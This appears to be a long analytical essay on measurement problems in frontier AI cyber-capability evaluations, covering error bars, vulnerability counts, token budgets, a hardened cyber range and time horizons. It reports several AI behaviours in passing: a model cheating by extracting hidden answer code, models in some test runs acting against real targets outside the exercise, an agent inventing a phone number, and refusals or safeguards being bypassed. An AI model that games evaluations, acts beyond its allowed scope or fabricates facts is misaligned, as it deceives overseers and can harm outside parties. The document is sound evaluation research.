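$$\text{Var}(S) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{nk}$$

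The first part comes from differences in success rate between tasks, and the second from luck within each task. Increasing $k$ shrinks only the second part, so an evaluator who treats all $nk$ runs as independent will usually overstate how much they know about similar tasks. Suppose a model attempts each of ten tasks ten times, and always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Treating the 100 runs as independent gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Grouping the runs by task, which statisticians call clustering, gives about 16 points, because there are only ten independent pieces of evidence.

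Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate error bars for language model evaluations. Citing that work, *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones evaluators typically report. AISI follows the same principle when it estimates how long a cyber task models can handle. It resamples both tasks and runs 1,000 times and measures how much the estimate changes. It excludes the cyber ranges from that estimate because it had only two in May.

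### Dropped runs and refusals

Evaluators also have to decide which runs belong in the denominator. Suppose two of Mythos Preview's seven failures had been technical crashes. Dropping them, much as AISI gave its Zero Energy result for completed runs only, would raise the success rate from 3 in 10 to 3 in 8, or 37.5%. Evaluators can also repeat failed runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did whenever a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes. This is harmless if the fault has nothing to do with the task. But if hard problems cause more timeouts, repeating only the runs that time out could bias the results towards success.

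How cheating is scored can greatly change a result. The research non-profit METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reviews transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published results.

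Refusals raise a similar problem, because a model that declines a task has not shown whether it could do it. Suppose a model refuses a quarter of the tasks in a suite and solves 60% of the rest. Scoring refusals as zero gives 45%, which is roughly what a user who gave up after one refusal would get. Leaving them out gives 60%, but this assumes that the refused tasks are no harder than the others. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, AISI had the better option of asking again, and a few repeats were enough to get past the refusals.

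### "Thousands of vulnerabilities"

Some of the most widely repeated figures about Mythos Preview have no denominator. When Anthropic announced the model, it claimed to have found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", according to a later analysis by the security company VulnCheck. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described the claim as "tens of thousands of bugs".

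A count of vulnerabilities may include problems the model flagged that nobody has checked, or only those an expert has confirmed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "candidates" for every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any checking. A large number of candidates may reflect how much code the model read more than how well it finds vulnerabilities.

Anthropic published many of the missing numbers on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme to secure critical software. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

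| Findings in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Everything the model reported | 23,019 |
| Findings that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked findings that were real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Checked findings that were real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

The model was usually right that a problem existed, but it often overrated the severity. Reviewers had checked only 28% of the 6,202 findings it rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62.4% of those they checked. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 genuine high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The projection is reasonable if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, but too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

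Anthropic's partners in the programme, about 50 organisations, had separately found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Several news reports merged this count with the open-source one. The Hacker News (2026) presented the 6,202 open-source findings as part of the 10,000. The Next Web also presented the confirmed vulnerabilities as part of the 10,000, and added that "only 97 have been patched". Together, these figures imply that developers had fixed about 1% of what the model found. But the 97 did not include fixes to the partners' software, and Mozilla alone had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing the model. The wording of Anthropic's update made the counts easy to confuse, because it first credits the 10,000 to "we and our approximately 50 partners" and later to the partners alone.

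The fairest denominator for patches is the number of vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. In May, it estimated that it had reported 530 of high or critical severity, of which 75 (14%) had patches. By 2 November, its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them (about 12%). These shares are poor measures of the model's skill because they depend mainly on how quickly maintainers can respond. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

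Outsiders can check little of this. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). VulnCheck noted that Anthropic's public list had stayed at 27 fixed vulnerabilities for nearly three weeks after its launch. Anthropic argues that publishing details before users have installed the patches would help attackers, and the software industry has long held the same view. But Anthropic could publish how much code it scanned and how much money it spent without revealing any vulnerabilities.

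A count of vulnerabilities can rise because people search harder with the same tools. Epoch AI ran into this problem in its June 2026 review. It was confident that Mythos Preview was a big advance at exploiting known vulnerabilities. On its index of about fifteen benchmarks, the model was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The best models had already saturated every public benchmark for finding new vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI used counts instead. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

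That apparent leap in capability may partly reflect spending, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI therefore left open how much better Mythos Preview was on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves the people who check the reports a lot of work.

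One of the hardest tests in the review was curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Its success rate was therefore one in five, compared with 90.6% in the open-source scan, probably because heavily audited code has fewer real flaws left to find, so false alarms tend to make up a larger share of the reports. The maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were. Four is a small number for a project like curl, even though it was 80% of what the model reported.

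## Test conditions: budget, tools, safeguards and defences

A model can get very different results on the same tasks, scored the same way, if the test conditions change. Evaluators have measured how much scores rise with better scaffolds and larger token budgets, but they know much less about how a model would perform against a security team that tries to stop it.

### Scaffolds

AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, which raised its score by nearly ten percentage points without any change to the model itself. They changed the tool for running commands, added known attack patterns to the instructions and reorganised the software to handle longer tasks. Each attempt at the cyber tasks was limited to 2.5 million tokens.

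The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed, which is like multiplying the token budget by nearly eight. A model can therefore do much more in one test than in another with the same token limit if the scaffolds differ.

The ten-point gain may be slightly too high. AISI's main text calls the test tasks its "development set", but the note under the chart describes a separate development set that AISI used for tuning. If AISI measured the gain on the same tasks it used to tune the scaffold, the gain on other tasks would probably be smaller. Still, AISI doesn't always tune its scaffolds this carefully, and it warns that its scores may understate what models can do.

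Scaffolds have mattered even more in software engineering. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks, AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds gave an "almost 40% increase" in average success over the best model with a minimal scaffold. AISI does not say whether this is a rise in percentage points or a proportional rise, which would be smaller. New models with minimal scaffolds scored lower than the previous generation's models with the best scaffolds. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark was running out of hard tasks.

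### Token budgets

When a model reaches its token limit, the run ends, and an attempt that was close to succeeding counts as a failure. For its April 2026 results, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on apprentice tasks and 50 million on expert tasks.

Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks with the larger budget of 50 million tokens. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task, but the two results are directly comparable only if the earlier models also had 50 million tokens. AISI's Trends Report charts the earlier results by difficulty level but gives no token limit for that chart. The scaffold experiment in the same report used 2.5 million tokens.

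If the older models had the smaller budget, a larger one might not have helped them much. The Decoder notes that on The Last Ones, the curve for GPT-4o flattens out early, while those for the newest models climb steeply past one million tokens. Mythos Preview, by contrast, would probably have scored below 73% on expert tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. The gap between old and new models therefore probably looks smaller with a small budget than with a large one, and neither budget gives the "true" gap.

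For The Last Ones, AISI plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens spent, up to 100 million. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. The model's 30% completion rate therefore applies to a budget of 100 million tokens and might have been higher with a larger one.

Three of the older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so a bend in their curves at 10 million could come from the drop in the number of runs.

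The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from these curves that defenders must spend more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. That may be too simple, since the older models' curves show that extra spending stops helping once a task is beyond a model. But his argument suggests that it is sensible to base a test budget on how much the attacker in question could afford. A limit that is realistic for a teenager working alone would be far too low for a criminal group expecting a large ransom.

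### The Zero Energy result

The range in AISI's announcement of 1 December 2026 simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin says AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on individual machines. The models started with a computer that could reach the network but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the research section, with only that objective from AISI and no planted route to follow.

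| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the task. Counting it as a failure would give a success rate of 92%. Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty, because the lower end of the Wilson interval is 76%.

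According to AISI, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also suggest that the range was not easy.

The result still depended on a large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least six of its 12 runs would have ended early under the 50-million limit that AISI set for its expert tasks, and the success rate would have been 50% at most. A limit of 2.5 million might well have produced a score of 0%, since even the quickest run cost about $50, which would buy roughly 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. The model might have used fewer tokens if it had known about a tighter limit, but it would have had to cut its use a great deal.

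### Conditions that push the score up or down

AISI listed many ways Zero Energy differed from a real target. Some made the models' task easier, and others probably made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect on the score, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion | Raises it |
| A router error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines | Raises it |
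| AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation | Raises it |
| The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Raises it, except against organisations that are slow to update |
| The company had no real users and no clutter of old systems | Probably lowers it, since attackers often exploit both |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear |
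| No human steered the models, and a better scaffold or bigger budget might have helped them | Lowers it |

These effects may not cancel out, and most of them have not been quantified. The router error is a particular problem because AISI wanted to know whether models could find their own way into a well-defended network, and the error removed part of the defence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the error can't fully explain why the newer models succeeded. But the task might have been impossible for them without the error, and only a rerun with the router fixed would settle whether it was.

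### Missing defenders

The lack of defenders also affects AISI results other than Zero Energy. In its paper on earlier ranges, AISI wrote that it had installed monitoring software but not set it up to block attacks, according to a commenter's quotation in dgavey's forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Alerts carried no penalty, so a model that set one off at every step could get the same score as a model that would have gone unnoticed, although the second would be more dangerous.

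The time an attack takes matters much more when defenders are monitoring the network. Suppose a security team has an independent 5% chance of catching an intruder each hour. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would go undetected about 45% of the time, compared with about 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. Two models that both score 100% on an undefended network could therefore have very different success rates on a defended one. The 5% is invented, and a real team's chances would depend on how noisy the attack was.

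Avoiding detection is also a separate skill, and some evidence suggests it has improved less than the others. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three groups of short challenges. Scores rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Zero Energy ran automated protection, so the models could not ignore detection entirely, but a network without a security team still gives little weight to evasion, the skill on which the two models were almost equal. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI's range was hardened too, but the two evaluators evidently used different standards.

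Real defenders vary so much that adding a team to the test would not give a single realistic answer either. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams, which attack organisations with their permission to test their defences. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two such exercises. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion and the other detected nothing, but the red teams eventually gained domain-wide control in both. Two cases can't establish how often defenders fail, and the attackers were human. But a test without defenders may be more realistic than it sounds for an organisation like the one that detected nothing.

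### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

When safeguards are on, a failed run could mean that the model lacked the skill or that it refused to use it. Evaluators can switch the safeguards off to measure what the model is able to do, and test separately how hard the safeguards are to get past.

A model's score without safeguards matters because safeguards can fail. When AISI jailbroke models, they answered harmful requests about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. The test that took more than seven hours of expert effort covered biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to bypass.

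Another reason to measure a model without its safeguards is that open-weight models may soon match it, and anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A closed model's score with safeguards off may therefore indicate what anyone will be able to run within a year.

An attacker who can get a model to answer forbidden questions may not be able to use it for a 15-hour network attack, which gives the company many more chances to notice. OpenAI says its monitoring for high-risk users considers a wider context and its safeguards are now better at connecting separate conversations. An attacker would have to evade these systems for the whole attack or keep opening new accounts.

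GPT-6 Astra's 100% on Zero Energy and its 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's jailbreak tests can't be combined to conclude that the public version would succeed 8.5% of the time. If each refusal were independent, someone who tried eight versions of one request would get an answer about half the time, while someone who needed answers to five different requests, with one try at each, would get all five about four times in a million. A real attack involves both retries and long chains of requests, and the outcomes of those attempts are not independent.

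The Zero Energy result therefore shows what the models could do for somebody who had removed or evaded the safeguards, under AISI's other conditions. It does not measure how often customers of the public product would succeed. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the model itself also differed slightly from the public one. Because the models worked alone, the test did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

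### AISI's wording and the headlines

AISI stated the main limitation in the opening paragraphs of its announcement, which explain that the safeguards were off and that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", such as in public use. The abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), repeats the point. But the announcement's title mentions only that the models had solved AISI's hardest range, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the new tests.

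News headlines reported the success but usually left out the test conditions. AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) and Kovacs's *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* (2026) at least made clear that this was a test. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) means roughly "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." It doesn't mention a test, so a reader could easily conclude that the public chatbot had broken into real British systems.

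The "five hours" in that headline, which Shanklin and Constantin also used, is the time of the quickest of 12 runs. The median was almost three times as long. The quickest time also tends to fall as evaluators do more runs, even if the model doesn't change, so it is a poor figure for comparing models. EconoTimes' headline calls 12 attempts at one network "12 tests", which suggests a much wider range of evidence than AISI had.

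Some coverage reported the test conditions. Constantin mentions in the subheading that the safeguards were off. Thesis9 asks in its headline whether GPT-6.2 Astra can hack a network on its own, and answers "Yes, in a test setting". In its first paragraph, it lists the missing security team, the disabled safeguards and the setup error, and warns that the result does not mean anyone could use the public version to break into a real company.

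### Tests in real settings

One response to artificial test conditions is to test models in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing this alongside ordinary benchmarks. In an open-world evaluation, a model attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually with real services and users. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill under test. The evaluators then closely read the record of what the model did instead of relying on a single score.

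Kapoor and colleagues, who include three AISI researchers, argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. If a task is precise enough to grade automatically, it is also precise enough to train for, so a model may do well on it without having the wider skill. But a capable model may fail because it runs into a test meant to block bots, or a limit on how often it can use a website. Benchmarks also need hundreds of runs, which keeps the budget for each run low. An Anthropic experiment in which AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, cost about $20,000, so nobody is likely to repeat it hundreds of times to get an average.

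In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it needed one avoidable intervention after forgetting where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review process. A benchmark that tested only the code would not have revealed either problem. The trial cost about $1,000, of which 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Writing the app took only $25 worth of tokens, so someone who saw only the total would greatly overestimate the cost of the work itself.

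This realism makes the results hard to compare. With only a few runs, luck can affect the results more than the choice of model does. If one model succeeds after a person has helped it twice and another fails without help, it is unclear which is better. The internet also changes, so a model attempting the same task a year later may find a solution online that did not exist before. A single success shows that a model can do the task, but it might succeed 5% of the time or 95% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success per dollar or over many attempts where that is affordable.

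Realistic tests of dangerous capabilities can cause real harm. AISI gave models internet access in a cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the models used it to act against real targets outside the exercise. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, including live monitoring of tests and tighter controls on internet access. These changes make testing safer, but they may also affect scores. A model that can't look something up online might fail a task it would have passed before, so comparisons between results from before and after the changes should account for the tools each model had.

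Zero Energy is a compromise between the two approaches. Like an open-world evaluation, it is one long task with no prepared solution. But it is a closed simulation that three models could attempt without outside help, so they could be compared. Work on real software with the owner's permission comes closer to actual conditions, as when Anthropic used AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox. However, the main aim of that project was to fix the browser, and Kapoor and colleagues count such projects as evaluations only if somebody systematically and publicly documents what the AI did.

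## Attempts to put different tests on one scale

Suppose a model scores 73% on one evaluator's expert tasks and another model scores 39% on a different evaluator's "hard" tasks. Readers can't tell from the two percentages which model is better. Demographers have a similar problem when they compare death rates in a country with a young population and one with an old population. They calculate what each country's rate would be if both had the same age structure. Researchers can adjust test scores in the same way if evaluators publish enough detail.

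### Reweighting to a fixed mix

The calculation takes the success rate in each difficulty tier and applies a mix that the reader chooses:

$$S^{*} = \sum_{k} W_k \, \hat p_k, \qquad \sum_k W_k = 1$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the model's success rate in tier $k$, and $W_k$ is that tier's share of the fixed task mix. Using the same shares for every model keeps differences in the mix from being mistaken for differences in ability.

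Reweighting one suite's results to match another's mix of difficulty levels only works if the levels mean the same thing in both. AISI's 70-task subset has 18, 25, 19 and 8 tasks, from the easiest level to the hardest. GPT-6 Astra's success rates on the four levels of one of Irregular's suites were 63%, 30%, 39% and 0%, which average 37.5% when weighted by AISI's task counts. Comparing that figure with an AISI score would be a mistake, because AISI defines its levels by years of human experience, and there is no reason to think that Irregular's "elite" tasks match AISI's "expert" ones.

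Evaluators therefore need to publish the success rate in each tier, the test conditions, and a definition of each tier precise enough for someone else to apply. Readers also need the number of tasks per tier, because a new mix can put a lot of weight on very few tasks. If success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every tier, and tier $k$ has $n_k$ tasks, the standard error is

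$$\text{SE}(S^{*}) = \sigma \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{W_k^2}{n_k}}$$

With AISI's task counts and an assumed $\sigma$ of 40 percentage points, the average score has a standard error of 4.8 points when the difficulty levels are weighted by their shares of the subset. Weighting them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from easiest to hardest, raises the standard error to 6.6 points, because 40% of the score then depends on eight tasks. A plain average of 37 tasks would have about the same standard error.

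Results for each task would be more useful than tier averages, since readers could regroup the tasks or leave out broken ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them as standard practice. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could publish these results under anonymous task numbers, without revealing the tasks.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

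Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does without difficulty labels. It works out how hard each task is from which models solved it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a common version with two parameters per task:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ solves task } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

The model's ability is $\theta_m$ and the task's difficulty is $b_j$. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, $a_j$, determines how sharply that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty. If $a_j$ is 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the task's difficulty and 88% of the time when it is two units above. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures.

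The predictions depend only on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. Two suites with no models and no tasks in common therefore produce two separate scales, and collecting more data within each suite would not connect them.

Suppose model X solves 73% of suite 1 and model Y solves 27% of suite 2. X might be much better, or suite 2 might be much harder. Now suppose a third model, Z, attempts both suites and solves 50% of the first and 12% of the second. Assume for simplicity that all tasks within a suite are equally hard, with a discrimination of 1. Converting each score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, gives Z about 0 on suite 1 and −2 on suite 2, so suite 2 is two units harder. X scores about +1 on suite 1 and Y about −1 on suite 2, each one unit above Z, so X and Y are equally able.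 Tasks that both X and Y had attempted could have linked the suites instead.

The comparison between X and Y can be no more precise than the scores for Z that link them. If Z's 12% came from 5 successes on 41 tasks, its 95% interval would run from about 5% to 26%. Y could then be anywhere from 0.9 units worse than X to 0.9 units better, even if every other score were exact. On a shared set of tasks, 0.9 units is the difference between scoring 50% and 71%.

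The American testing body, CAISI, combines cyber results using a method inspired by item response theory. On the scale in its joint report with UK AISI, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves a task 50% of the time would solve it 91% of the time after gaining 400 points, while one that starts at 1% would reach only 9%. These count as equal improvements on the scale, but they may not be equally dangerous. The essay *General capability* argues that any benchmark has this problem, since a slight rise in score may reflect an enormous gain in ability and a large rise hardly any.

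The method also works poorly when a test is far too easy or too hard for a model. Epoch AI, which uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks, notes that models far above a benchmark's difficulty all score near 100%, and those far below it all score near 0%. A perfect score sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum, unless the analyst assumes something about how able models are likely to be.

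Exam boards can calibrate their questions on thousands of pupils, but AI evaluators have far fewer models to use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight benchmarks for refusals and truthfulness. To check how stable their estimates were, they split the models into two halves and used the first half to pick the 25 items in one benchmark that best separated high-scoring from low-scoring models. When they re-estimated this separating power, called discrimination, on the second half, it was only 28% of the first estimate. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. Estimates from a hacking suite that only ten models had attempted would probably be much less stable.

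A single ability score also assumes that models differ mainly in one respect. In the same study, one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Epoch AI's overall index has a similar problem. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the index puts GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Anyone judging which model is more worrying for a particular kind of attack would want the separate scores.

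### Replacing the percentage with a time

METR's approach, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. In principle, two suites can then share a scale even if they have no tasks or models in common. METR fits a curve for each model, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

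where $t$ is the human time. If $t$ is in minutes, $a$ is the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and $b$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. To find the task length $t_p$ at which the model succeeds with probability $p$, set the expression in the exponent equal to the log-odds of $p$ and solve:

$$a - b\log_2 t_p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_p = 2^{\left(a - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/b}$$

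At 50% the logarithm of the odds is zero, and at 80% it is $\ln 4$, or about 1.386. The two horizons are therefore

$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b}, \qquad t_{80} = 2^{(a - 1.386)/b}$$

A single horizon isn't enough to determine which of two models is more capable. For example, a model with $a = 4.2$ and $b = 0.7$ would have a 50% horizon of $2^6$, or 64 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. A second model with $a = 8.4$ and $b = 1.4$ would have the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, twice as long as the first model's. Yet on eight-hour tasks the second model would succeed only 2% of the time, compared with 12% for the first.

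A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

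### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI estimates horizons for its capture-the-flag tasks at 80% reliability, then fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

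AISI's February estimate did not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check leaves the tasks unchanged, and they are the weaker part of the evidence. AISI had human timings for just over a third of the suite, and only a few for the six longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had near-perfect scores on those six, so the results put almost no upper limit on their time horizons.

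AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time and still calculate a horizon for the newest ones. This cap shortens every horizon. It probably also makes progress look slower, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 1 hour with the cap and 1.2 hours without it, while a model released ten months later has 4 hours with the cap and 12 without. The horizon then doubles every five months with the cap and about every three months without it.

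### How the choice of tasks still matters

A time horizon doesn't average over a mix of tasks, but it still depends on which tasks evaluators choose, because it comes from a curve fitted to the results on a particular set. A few long tasks can have a huge effect on that curve, for example when a model solves 95% of the one-hour tasks in a suite that also contains six ten-hour tasks.

| Ten-hour tasks solved | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
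|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 3 of 6 | 3.4 hours | 10 hours |
| 5 of 6 | 15 hours | 160 hours |

Replacing two of the long tasks with harder or easier ones can move the model from one row to the next. The 160-hour figure is an extrapolation, since no task in the suite takes more than ten hours. If the model solved all six long tasks, its success rate would be higher on them than on the short ones, and the curve would give no meaningful horizon.

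METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, lowers this to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because they include a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the drop probably showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

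METR also tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as warning, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". By May 2026, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

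Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If every time in a suite were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grew with task length would also change the doubling time. This could happen if evaluators gave the hardest tasks to their strongest experts, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

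Increasing a time horizon by the same factor isn't equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data on 228 tasks and 26 models how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI that improves steadily will therefore seem to improve faster as its horizon crosses that range. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% cyber horizon at 16 minutes, so if difficulty is similarly flat across AISI's tasks in that range, this could account for some of the apparent acceleration.

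Item response theory could help where human timings are missing. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from models' results on several benchmarks, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into time. This could fill gaps within the range of task lengths that people have timed, but estimates for much longer tasks would still be extrapolations.

### Software horizons and newer estimates

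METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and some cybersecurity. Using METR's data, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to hacking tasks with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the resulting doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

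METR updated its estimates on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

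| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
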